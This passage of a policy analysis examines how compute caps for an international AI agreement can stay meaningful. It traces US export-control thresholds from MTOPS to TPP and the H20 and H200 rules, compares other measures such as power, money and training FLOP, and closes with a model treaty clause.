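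One objection is that useful experiments can be tiny. The largest ones in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used about 10^18 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in roughly a minute. Such work would go undetected under any compute limit, so enforcement would depend on watching people. However, small experiments don't reliably show what works at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer's advantage is 10 to 50 times at large scale, while some methods that help large models do nothing for small ones or make them worse. Researchers limited to small runs would probably miss some of these methods.

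A ban would also not affect methods and models that are already public. Improvements in data may be especially hard to police because far more people can write and check examples than can design a new kind of model. AI systems could also take over part of the research, in which case interviews with a few thousand specialists would reveal less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that such automation could speed up algorithmic progress.

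Restricting research would also have downsides for everyone else. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accept that an agreement would mean losing some benefits of AI and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They consider this preferable to the risk of human extinction. Someone who thinks that risk is small, or that better methods are also needed to make AI safe, could reasonably disagree.

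Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of a research ban on the rate of progress to future work. Even with a fairly successful ban, a cap might have to be lowered over time. If the ban slowed progress from 3 times a year to 1.5, then after three years a cluster of 4.7 H100e, less compute than two of Nvidia's current GB300s, would match a cluster of 16 H100e today.

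## What became of earlier limits written as fixed performance figures?

Governments have changed or dropped nearly every fixed performance limit they set on computing hardware. Between 1993 and 2002 the United States raised its limit on computer exports seven times, by a factor of almost 1,000 overall, and in 2006 it also stopped using the unit the limit was written in. Its limits on AI chips, introduced in 2022, have also needed frequent changes, partly because Nvidia redesigned chips to score just below them.

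Most of these rules restricted exports rather than ownership, so they are an imperfect guide to how a treaty cap would fare. But officials still had to choose a number, defend it, and decide what to do when ordinary hardware exceeded it.

### Computers and the MTOPS

The US government controlled exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design weapons, simulate nuclear tests and break codes. It measured a computer by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department office then in charge of export controls, gives the calculation. One first works out the rate $R$ of each processing unit, in millions of operations per second, and adjusts it for the length of the numbers in bits, $WL$:

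$$TP = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{WL}{96}\right)$$

A 64-bit operation counts in full, a 32-bit one as two-thirds and a 16-bit one as half. TPP, the later measure for AI chips, would count the 16-bit operation as only a quarter of a 64-bit one. The units are then added up, from fastest to slowest:

$$CTP = TP_1 + C_2\,TP_2 + \dots + C_n\,TP_n$$

Each coefficient $C$ reduces a processor's contribution to the total, because processors working together rarely deliver the sum of their speeds. For processors that don't share memory, it starts at 0.75 and falls to 0.30 beyond the 256th. Slow links can lower it further, but only if they run below 20 megabytes per second. The H100's links are more than 20,000 times faster than that, so the reduction for slow links would now have no effect.

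The formula also did not add together the performance of computers joined by an ordinary local network, so a buyer could link many machines that each fell below the limit.

The most disputed limits applied to about 50 countries that the rules called tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for the US Congress, traces most of the changes. The first two rows below show the general definition of a supercomputer, and the others show the level above which an exporter needed a licence for tier 3 countries.

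| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian level stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold over the next two and a half. By 2004 a new desktop typically scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many home computers would have needed a licence for China under the 1996 rule. These desktops also scored at least 30 times the 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. An H100 would score several hundred million MTOPS.

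### Apple's G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer subject to US export controls, on 31 August 1999. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials then had ten days to object, and if they did, the seller needed a licence. Apple's advertising exaggerated this restriction by claiming that the government had classified the computer as a weapon, and a television commercial surrounded it with tanks.

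The G4's vector unit alone gave the computer an estimated score of about 2,300 MTOPS. The unit, which applies one instruction to several numbers at once, could do four 32-bit multiplications and four additions per clock cycle, or 2,000 million of each per second at 500 megahertz. Under the formula, the multiplications count for 2,000 × 2/3 = 1,333 MTOPS and the additions, after the 0.75 discount, for another 1,000.

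President Clinton had already told Congress on 26 July that he would raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law required a six-month wait before the change took effect. The G4 appeared five weeks into the wait. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000, members discussed a bill, supported by computer exporters, to shorten the 180-day review. Congress later reduced the review to 60 days.

The formula was also part of the problem, because it counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun to do quickly for sound and video. By 2006 the government had concluded that counting these operations could overstate a computer's performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. The G4's vector unit was built for operations of this kind.

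### The critics of MTOPS

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart questioned the use of MTOPS in 1995, in a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the three concluded that better technology, its worldwide spread and new uses for it had made MTOPS a poor basis for export control. For the short term, they recommended a lower and an upper threshold based on important military applications, and they wanted the government to accept that it could not control some technologies.

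Their advice compares the performance a military application needs with the performance anybody can buy. A limit between the two makes sense as long as the application needs more than the market offers. Once ordinary computers are fast enough for the application, a limit low enough to cover it can't be enforced, and a higher one doesn't protect anything.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, complained repeatedly that officials set the limits without working out either quantity properly. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examines the increase to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration had justified the increase by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would score close to 190,000, would be widely available by early 2002. The prediction came from the computer industry, and the Commerce Department did no formal study of its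 own. When GAO contacted the ten companies named in the justification, only Unisys was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to make one.

The limit was therefore too low for the market in 1999 and too high in 2002. The increase also didn't seem necessary to meet demand from the restricted countries. In 2001, the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15.

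GAO also found that the administration had barely considered what other countries might do with the extra computing power. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the US Defense Department's own computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report concluded that 10,000 MTOPS would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers, but the limit had already passed that level in 1999. Defense officials told GAO that the figure was based on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military applications.

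The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough and had covered national security. The State Department admitted gaps in the analysis but thought the main conclusion was right, because buyers could link smaller computers into clusters. GAO cited an October 2001 Defense Department study that found a cluster was less capable than a single high-performance computer. Clusters were also hard to run without the manufacturer's software. This objection was reasonable at the time but weakened as clusters improved.

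GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, also recommended abandoning the unit itself, MTOPS, in reports published in 2000 and 2001. GAO objected to MTOPS partly because it did not account for how quickly a computer retrieves data from memory or how the computer's parts are connected. H100-equivalents have the same weaknesses. Supporters of MTOPS thought an imperfect measure was better than none, and pointed out that the government could raise the limit as technology advanced.

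### A new unit in 2006

The replacement was adjusted peak performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the change. The bureau, which had taken over export controls at the Commerce Department, counted only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits and weighted them by the type of processor:

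$$APP = \sum_i W_i \times R_i$$

$R_i$ is the processor's 64-bit rate in TFLOP/s. The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised kind used in some expensive supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The weights differ because the two kinds achieved different fractions of their peak speed on real programs, although the bureau calls the 0.3 a rough approximation. A licence was necessary above 0.75 WT, which is 2.5 TFLOP/s of ordinary processors or 0.83 TFLOP/s of vector processors.

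This let the government keep controlling specialised machines but stop controlling clusters of ordinary processors, which China could already build. The bureau had considered other measures, including ones that counted memory bandwidth or the links between processors. It rejected them because they were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to reveal even more confidential data.

The 2006 rule also corrected an outdated figure in a section on processing licence applications. In the 1990s that section had exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from one kind of review. The government raised the main limit several times but overlooked this figure each time, so after 1998 the exemption no longer covered any computer that needed a licence.

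The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates such controls, agreed in December 2009 to raise the new limit as well. The US President's report to Congress followed on 7 February 2011, according to the text of the rule in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The limit doubled to 1.5 WT that year, and further increases followed.

APP is a poor measure of AI hardware because Nvidia has sacrificed 64-bit speed to make room for shorter formats. A B300 does only about 1.3 TFLOP/s at 64 bits. If it counts as an ordinary processor, it scores 0.4 WT, about half the 2006 limit for an entire computer. The government therefore needed another measure to restrict AI chips.

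### AI chips: the 2022 rule

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the two conditions, which a chip had to meet at the same time:

- TPP of at least 4,800
- total input and output bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second

The A100 just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market with links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so slower links alone were enough to exempt it, however fast its arithmetic was. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100 and counts as one H100e.

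Slower links hinder training, but good software can partly make up for them. Del Sozzo and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek relied on a few thousand H800s and wrote its software to get around the chips' slower links.

### Performance density

A year later, in October 2023, the bureau removed the condition on links and made a TPP of 4,800 enough on its own, which covered the A800 and H800. It also added limits on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip now came under the rules if it had any of these:

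- TPP of at least 4,800
- TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The density limits were meant to stop companies from selling the same computing power in smaller pieces. The H100's die has an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 19.4. If Nvidia split the design into four chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, and a buyer could connect four of them to recover the original computing power. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would cover it.

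A designer can lower a chip's performance density only by making the chip larger or slower. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimetres to stay below a density of 3.2. That is almost as much silicon as an H100 uses, so permitted chips are an expensive way to buy computing power. The rule doesn't cover chips below its lowest TPP threshold, and cutting an H100 into ten would give chips under that threshold, with a TPP of 1,582 each, though connecting ten times as many chips has its own drawbacks.

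The 4,800 limit also covered a consumer product, as the MTOPS limit had with the G4. Baker and colleagues calculated that a high-end gaming card counts as a third of an H100, which would give it a TPP of about 5,200. Nvidia soon made the RTX 4090 D, a slower version of its best gaming card, for China.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the 2023 rule. Its die is as large as the H100's, but its TPP is 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density is therefore 2.9, under the limit of 3.2 for chips in its TPP range.

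TPP and density both measure arithmetic, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory and bandwidth than the H100. That is why the H20 can generate text slightly faster. In December 2024, the bureau restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the restriction doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company therefore couldn't buy the H20's type of memory separately but could buy it as part of an H20.

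In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

The table summarises what each limit left out.

| Limit | Chip designed to fit | Its score | What the limit didn't measure |
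|---|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s (2022) | H800 | TPP 15,824, links of 400 GB/s | Arithmetic, if the links were slow enough |
| TPP and density (2023) | H20 | TPP 2,368, density 2.9 | Memory size and bandwidth |

These limits stayed the same while chips sold in the United States kept improving. The H100 had nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300 at 23.6 times the best chip Nvidia could export under the 2025 rules. The widening gap suited the aim of keeping a lead over China, but it also gave Chinese companies more reason to design their own chips, smuggle foreign ones or rent them abroad.

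### Limits on totals

A limit on each chip doesn't restrict how many a country can buy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, added limits on totals. It exempted the United States and 18 close allies, barred sales to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and gave each of the remaining countries an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

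$$\frac{790{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 49{,}900 \text{ H100s}$$

This allocation was fixed for the three years. A country could fill it with 50,000 H100s, about 13,000 GB300s or roughly 4,000 Rubins. By the 8-bit rule, those GB300s would count as only about 33,000 H100e. The allocation was about 0.25% of the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. If that total reaches 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, as Dean forecast, the share would fall to 0.05%.

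Other quotas in the rule did grow. A company from one of these countries could apply for approved status, with a quota that rose on a published schedule to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s. Large cloud companies from the United States and allied countries could get a different status that let them place up to 7% of their own AI computing power in any one capped country, so their quota would grow as they added computing power.

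Chips below the per-chip thresholds, such as the H20, didn't count towards any of these quotas. The H20s that Nvidia sold in the first quarter of 2025 came to 54,000 H100e, more than a friendly country's three-year allocation. The H20's main market was China, which had no allocation.

The rule's main requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The quotas never operated, so nobody knows whether the schedule would have kept up with demand.

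A US limit on clusters lasted somewhat longer. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, only required companies to report any cluster in the United States that could theoretically do 10^20 operations per second for AI training, if the machines were in one data centre and had links of over 100 gigabits per second. The order allowed the Commerce Department to update the figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the department did so.

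The order counted integer and floating-point operations alike and did not specify the number of bits. At dense rates, reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, 50,500 H100s at 8 bits, or 6,700 GB300s at 4 bits. The largest AI data centre of August 2024 had a capacity of 80,000 H100e. If it was a single cluster of H100s, it was above the reporting limit at 8 bits and below it at 16 bits. By June 2025 the largest data centre was well above the limit in either format.

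### The 2026 rule for H200-class chips

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell the H200 and MI325X to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The detailed conditions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Before then, officials normally refused a licence for such chips. Under the new rule they consider each application if the chip has:

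- a TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second

The bureau evidently chose these figures to fit existing chips. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900 and 6,000. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, at about 36,000 and 8,000. The TPP limit is equal to 1.33 H100-equivalents.

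Memory bandwidth now has its own limit, which it didn't have in the 2023 rule. The bureau also no longer relies only on manufacturers' claims, and an independent US laboratory must check samples from every shipment, including their TPP, memory and links.

Another condition caps the total TPP of a product that China can receive at half the total that US customers have received of the same product. Because both totals are for one type of chip, the limit is one chip exported for every two sold in the US. If US customers had bought a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000, about ten times the AI Diffusion Rule's allocation for a country.

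The cap adjusts as US sales grow, so nobody has to revise it. It also discourages companies from designing another chip like the H20, because sales to China are limited to half of US sales, and a chip with no US sales couldn't be sold there. However, the cap applies to each product separately, so China's total could still grow as more products qualify. US congressman John Moolenaar had instead proposed limiting China's total computing power to a share of America's.

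The performance limits are fixed, and they are already becoming outdated. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that allowing exports of the H200 narrows the gap between the best US chip and the best exportable one from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If Rubin's provisional figures hold, the gap will widen again to about 13 times. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said when the rule came out that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but the rule has no schedule for updating its limits.

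### How often, how late and at what cost

Of the eight MTOPS levels in the table, only those from 1996 and 2002 lasted much more than two years. The 2002 level lasted over four years, while the government was looking for a better unit. The first limit for AI chips lasted a year, and the second lasted 18 months before the government changed its treatment of the H20.

Officials usually reacted to new products. They could have predicted the general trend, but not which part of a chip designers would change. A schedule that raised the TPP limit by a set percentage each year would not have prevented the H800 or the H20, because in both cases the problem was what the limit measured.

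Changing the limits also took time because Congress had a six-month review and the Wassenaar Arrangement needed all its members to agree. The United States avoided waiting for the other members by raising its own limit to 190,000 MTOPS while theirs was still 28,000. GAO reported that this gave American exporters an advantage and might make later agreements harder to reach.

Late revisions also wasted inspectors' time. The United States was supposed to check how buyers used exported computers, and by January 2002 about 700 checks in China were outstanding. An official testified that the backlog included computers no longer advanced enough to need a licence. China had also refused inspectors access to some advanced computers with potential military uses.

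A limit that needs frequent revision can still be useful in the meantime. GAO found that the countries of concern had struggled to build high-performance computers themselves, which suggests the MTOPS limits kept some computing power from them. The H20 was good at inference but much weaker than an H100 for training. According to figures cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues, Huawei's production capacity was about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, so China could not easily replace the chips it couldn't import.

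Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that such gains last. They cite Britain's failed attempt to keep its textile machinery from other countries during the industrial revolution. But export controls are often meant to preserve a lead, so delaying a rival by a few years may be enough. The limit can then rise with the market and still cover the newest machines.

The MTOPS limit stayed enforceable because the government raised it to exempt whatever had become common, even after computers useful for designing nuclear weapons fell below it. A safety cap can't rise this way if it is meant to keep anyone from having a particular capability.

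## How can a compute limit be kept meaningful?

To stay meaningful, a compute limit needs a measure that is hard to evade with new chips and a reliable way to update the limit. Experts can revise the limit as chips and training methods improve, or the law can tie it in advance to a schedule or to another country's computing power. Switching to a newer reference chip has no effect unless the conversion rule also changes.

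### Revision by a technical body

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the definitions. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the technical body's director could immediately change the cap on clusters, the limits on training runs or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either member could veto it.

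This procedure can address any cause of erosion, whether a new chip, lower prices or a better training method. The technical body would have evidence for its decisions, because it would monitor training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and see how capable the resulting models were. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for pausing AI development worldwide, also recommends adjusting compute limits according to tests of models.

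The director's emergency power would be most useful after a sudden breakthrough. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by only about 9% in thirty days, so a month's delay in lowering the cap does little harm. A breakthrough as large as the transformer, which cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, would justify lowering the cap from 16 H100e to about 2 on the same day.

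However, an emergency reduction in the cap might lapse before owners had to comply. The draft gives governments 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all clusters above the cap and bring them into monitored facilities. If newly covered clusters got the same 120 days, the reduction would expire 90 days before the deadline.

If the council can't agree, the existing cap stays in place. This does little harm when the proposal was to raise the cap to benefit ordinary users, but it is dangerous when the proposal was to lower it, because better training methods let a cluster of the same size do more each year. Either government could block a reduction to protect its own laboratories' use of many small clusters, or to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that few parties would have to agree to a change. That avoids the delays of larger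 groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, but two rivals can still deadlock.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* explains that under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can update the limit on training compute without the full approval of Parliament. The United States and China have no common authority that could update a limit for them.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends regularly updating both the accounting standards and the limits. For an H100e cap, the accounting standard is the conversion rule. The draft agreement lets the director change the size of the cap in an emergency, but not the definition of an H100-equivalent. If someone built a chip that exploited a flaw in the definition, the director could only lower the cap for everyone until the council agreed on a correction.

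### Automatic schedules

A schedule fixes the future changes in advance:

$$C_t = C_0 \times s^{\,t}$$

$C_0$ is the initial cap and $s$ is the factor by which the cap changes each year. The governments must choose an aim before they can write the schedule, because $s$ has to be above 1 to keep exempting small buyers and below 1 to keep unmonitored users from gaining a given capability.

The main advantage is that a deadlock no longer leaves the old cap in place, because the cap changes on the set date unless the parties agree to stop it.

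The main weakness of lowering the cap on a schedule is that nobody knows the right rate. *The Closing Window* cites estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3x to 60x per year. Suppose a treaty divides the cap by three each year. If progress is 6x per year, the cap will be eight times too high after three years. If a research ban slows progress to 1.5x per year, the cap will be eight times too low after three years. A schedule is therefore more useful as a default than as a replacement for revision, because the parties can override a default when they have better evidence.

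### Limits that follow the largest training run

A relative limit avoids forecasting because it follows something regulators can measure, such as the size of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) compares fixed and relative limits on training compute. By April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the limit in the EU's AI Act. The paper's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above that limit, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

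The relative count stays stable because of how developers divide their computing power. In the data from 2017 to 2023, models ten times as large received about ten times as much of the total training compute. If that pattern holds exactly, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest is:

$$N \approx \frac{\ln 10}{q}$$

Here $q$ is the largest run's share of all the compute used to train that year's models. If $q$ is 15%, the rule covers about 15 models, no matter how much total compute grows.

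A limit that rises with every record training run helps a regulator that can examine only a certain number of models, but it doesn't keep dangerous capabilities under supervision. Kumar and Manning estimate that training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, so a model big enough to need supervision one year could be exempt a year or two later.

### Moolenaar's 10% limit

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed a relative limit that would hold China's total AI computing power to 10% of America's in a letter to the US Commerce Secretary on 25 August 2025. ChinaTalk dates the proposal to December. A committee letter dated 12 December 2025 argues that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip, but it does not include the 10% limit.

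The August letter combines the limit on the total with a "rolling technical threshold" for each chip. US companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best one China could make in commercially significant numbers. Officials would compare chips by TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of their links, using a yearly assessment by US intelligence agencies. ChinaTalk describes memory and network bandwidth as part of the 10% calculation, but in the letter they apply only to individual chips. The letter doesn't specify a unit for the totals.

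Unlike a limit on single chips, the 10% limit restricts how much computing power a country can buy in total, and it rises automatically as the US total grows. But officials would have to measure both totals, and nobody knows either one precisely.

According to the December letter, the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power. Three-quarters of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is 15 million, so China's limit would have been 1.5 million. ChinaTalk estimates that China had 2.5 to 2.8 million in 2026. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million at the end of 2025, including about 660,000 that were smuggled. By these estimates, China was already over the limit, and the Commerce Department would have had to refuse all licences until the US total grew.

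The result depends on which chips count. Moolenaar's letter defines China's total as its own production plus "chips sold into China", which may or may not include smuggled ones. Leaving them out would reduce Epoch AI's implied total to about 1.3 million, under the limit. The number of smuggled chips is so uncertain that Epoch AI's 90% interval for it is nearly as wide as the whole limit. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the letter's definition doesn't cover.

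The US total is uncertain too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Officials would also have to decide whether to count chips owned by US companies or chips in the United States, since US companies have data centres abroad.

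The conversion rule would also affect the ratio, because the American stock contains more of the newest chips. If the 15 million H100e includes 2 million GB300s, those chips count as 5 million H100e under the 8-bit rule but would count as 7.6 million by TPP. Switching to TPP would therefore, with no change in either country's chips, raise the US total to 17.6 million and China's limit to 1.76 million.

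A more basic objection is that a relative limit allows China's absolute capability to keep rising. If US computing power doubles every year, China's limit will reach the 2025 US total after:

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 2} \approx 3.3 \text{ years}$$

A limit that holds China to a fixed share of US computing power would rise whenever the US built more data centres at home. If US computing power triples every year, the limit will grow tenfold in 2.1 years. Better training methods would let China do more with the same hardware in the meantime. A relative limit therefore can't stop either country from building a dangerous system.

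Export licences are also limited because they control only what China imports. If Chinese factories produced enough chips to exceed 10% of the US total, refusing every licence wouldn't enforce the limit.

The threshold for each chip is similar to a "floating technical benchmark" that Moolenaar had suggested in July 2025, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). To apply it, officials must decide which chip is China's best domestic product. The December letter cites findings that critical parts of Huawei's Ascend 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, and describes the planned 910D, which a Chinese factory would make, as less capable. If the 910C doesn't count as Chinese, the threshold would have to be lower. If China's own chips improve, the rule also lets it buy better American ones.

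### A newer reference chip

As H100s disappear from use, analysts may want to express computing power in units of a newer chip. Statisticians face a similar problem when they update the basket of goods behind a price index. They price the old and new baskets in the same month, then scale the new series to match the old one in that month. If the old index stood at 150 in December, and the new basket cost $200 in December and $210 in June, the index for June is:

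$$150 \times \frac{210}{200} = 157.5$$

Switching an index to a new basket can change its growth rate because the new basket contains different goods. Replacing a reference chip, by contrast, only divides every chip's score by the same number, like converting metres to feet.

The table uses two invented chips. Chip A does 2,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and has no 4-bit mode, so it does 4-bit work at the same speed. Its memory bandwidth is 3 terabytes per second. Chip B does 5,000 TFLOP/s at 8 bits and 15,000 at 4 bits, and its memory bandwidth is 6 terabytes per second. The original cap allows 16 of chip A, and each row sets the new cap so that 16 of chip A are still exactly at the limit.

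| Reference chip and rule | Score of A | Score of B | Cap | Number of A allowed | Number of B allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 8-bit speed | 1 | 2.5 | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| B, 8-bit speed | 0.4 | 1 | 6.4 | 16 | 6 |
| B, 4-bit speed | 0.13 | 1 | 2.1 | 16 | 2 |
| B, 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth | 0.45 | 1 | 7.2 | 16 | 7 |

The last row multiplies the ratios for speed and bandwidth and takes the square root.

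Changing the reference chip from A to B doesn't change how much compute an owner can have, but changing the rule for comparing chips does, because B has 2.5 times A's performance at 8 bits and 7.5 times at 4 bits. Replacing H100e with Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index would also change how much an owner can have.

Re-basing a legal cap can also change it by accident in two ways. First, if the governments adopted B as the unit but kept the number 16, an owner could have 40 of chip A. Second, when the rule changes, the governments have to choose which cluster stays exactly at the limit. In the 4-bit row, keeping the 6.4 units from the row above would still allow 6 of chip B, but it would raise the limit for chip A to 48.

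### Other things a limit could count

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. Computing hardware is well suited to measurement. Baker and colleagues find it both fairly specialised and physically large compared with the other resources that AI development needs. Data and algorithms take up little space, and electricity and water have many other uses.

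A cap on ownership is also simpler to verify than a rule about use. According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector checking a cap needs only a declaration of what a party owns and confidence that it has no large hidden clusters, and doesn't have to know what the chips are doing.

A cap can cover arithmetic, memory and the links between chips together. This makes it harder to design a chip like the H20, which had little of what the rule measured but was strong in other respects. The rule should apply to any cluster that exceeds at least one of the limits, because if a cluster had to exceed all of them, a designer could escape the rule by reducing just one. But more limits mean more numbers that can become outdated. Scher and colleagues chose the draft's limit of 25 gigabits per second for links between servers because internet connections outside data centres are slower. Faster home connections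 would undermine that reasoning, as would training methods that need less communication. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such methods to make limits harder to maintain.

Benchmarks would measure what a cluster can actually do, but an owner subject to a legal limit would want a low score and could get one by running poor software. Inspectors would therefore have to tune the system themselves and repeat the test whenever better software appeared.

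Total training FLOP is closer to what a safety agreement is meant to limit, but limiting it requires monitoring how people use their chips. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which inspectors measure a cluster's power use, estimate how many operations it did, and check whether the declared training runs account for them all. The estimate depends on the utilisation they assume. If inspectors assume 40% and the operator reaches 50%, the operator gets a quarter more computation than the inspectors estimate. If they assume 50% and an honest operator reaches only 40%, a fifth of the estimated operations will seem undeclared.

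A limit on training FLOP also misses distillation and extra computation after training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Hooker's argument that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk changes quickly. This is a strong argument against leaving a threshold unchanged, but a weaker one against a threshold that is revised.

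A power limit doesn't depend on number formats or conversion rules. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, although inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and generators. But other businesses use similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts, as well as smelters and paper mills. A fixed power limit also allows more computation as chips do more work per watt.

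A dollar limit best exempts small buyers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. But some companies get more computing power per dollar than others. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, $500,000 would buy 19 H100s, or about 120 of Google's TPU v6e chips at the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, and those TPUs count as 113 H100e. A company could also set low internal prices or rent its chips, so a dollar limit would need detailed accounting rules.

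| Measure | Ease of verification | Room for manipulation | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic (H100e) | Easy once inspectors know which chips an owner has | Designers can improve features that the rule undercounts | The computing rate stays fixed, but the capability it buys rises |
| Arithmetic, memory and links | Fairly easy, though inspectors must also check the links | Smaller, because a cluster must stay under every limit | Each limit becomes outdated at its own pace |
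| Measured benchmarks | Hard, because inspectors need the hardware and good software | Large, because an owner can slow the software down | Poor, because software and models change within months |
| Total training FLOP | Hard, because inspectors must know how owners use their chips | Distillation and extra computation after training | The capability it allows rises as methods improve |
| Power | Easy for a known site, but other businesses look similar | Hidden power supplies | Allows about 40% more arithmetic each year |
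| Money | Requires access to accounts | Internal prices, rentals and discounts | Allows about 49% more arithmetic each year |

Combining arithmetic and memory seems the best compromise for a cap on small clusters. Inspectors can work out both from a list of chips, and a cap that uses both is harder to get around than one that uses either alone. Power and money are more useful as supporting evidence, since inspectors can find a cluster by following up an unexplained electricity bill or a large purchase.

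### A model clause

The following clause keeps the numbers in the draft agreement but specifies how to apply and change them. The draft's definition of a cluster would still apply.

1. One H100-equivalent is a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824.
2. To calculate a chip's TPP, take its peak dense rate in TFLOP/s, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Multiply this rate by the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. Do this for every floating-point and integer format that the chip supports, and use the highest result. Sparse rates do not count.
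3. Use the rates that the manufacturer publishes, unless the technical body measures a higher one.
4. A chip or cluster must be in a monitored facility if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Memory built into the processor counts.
5. The technical body decides how many H100-equivalents a chip has. An owner may appeal, but the decision applies during the appeal.
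6. The technical body reviews both limits and the conversion rule every year, and publishes its advice by 1 March. The Executive Council decides by 1 June.
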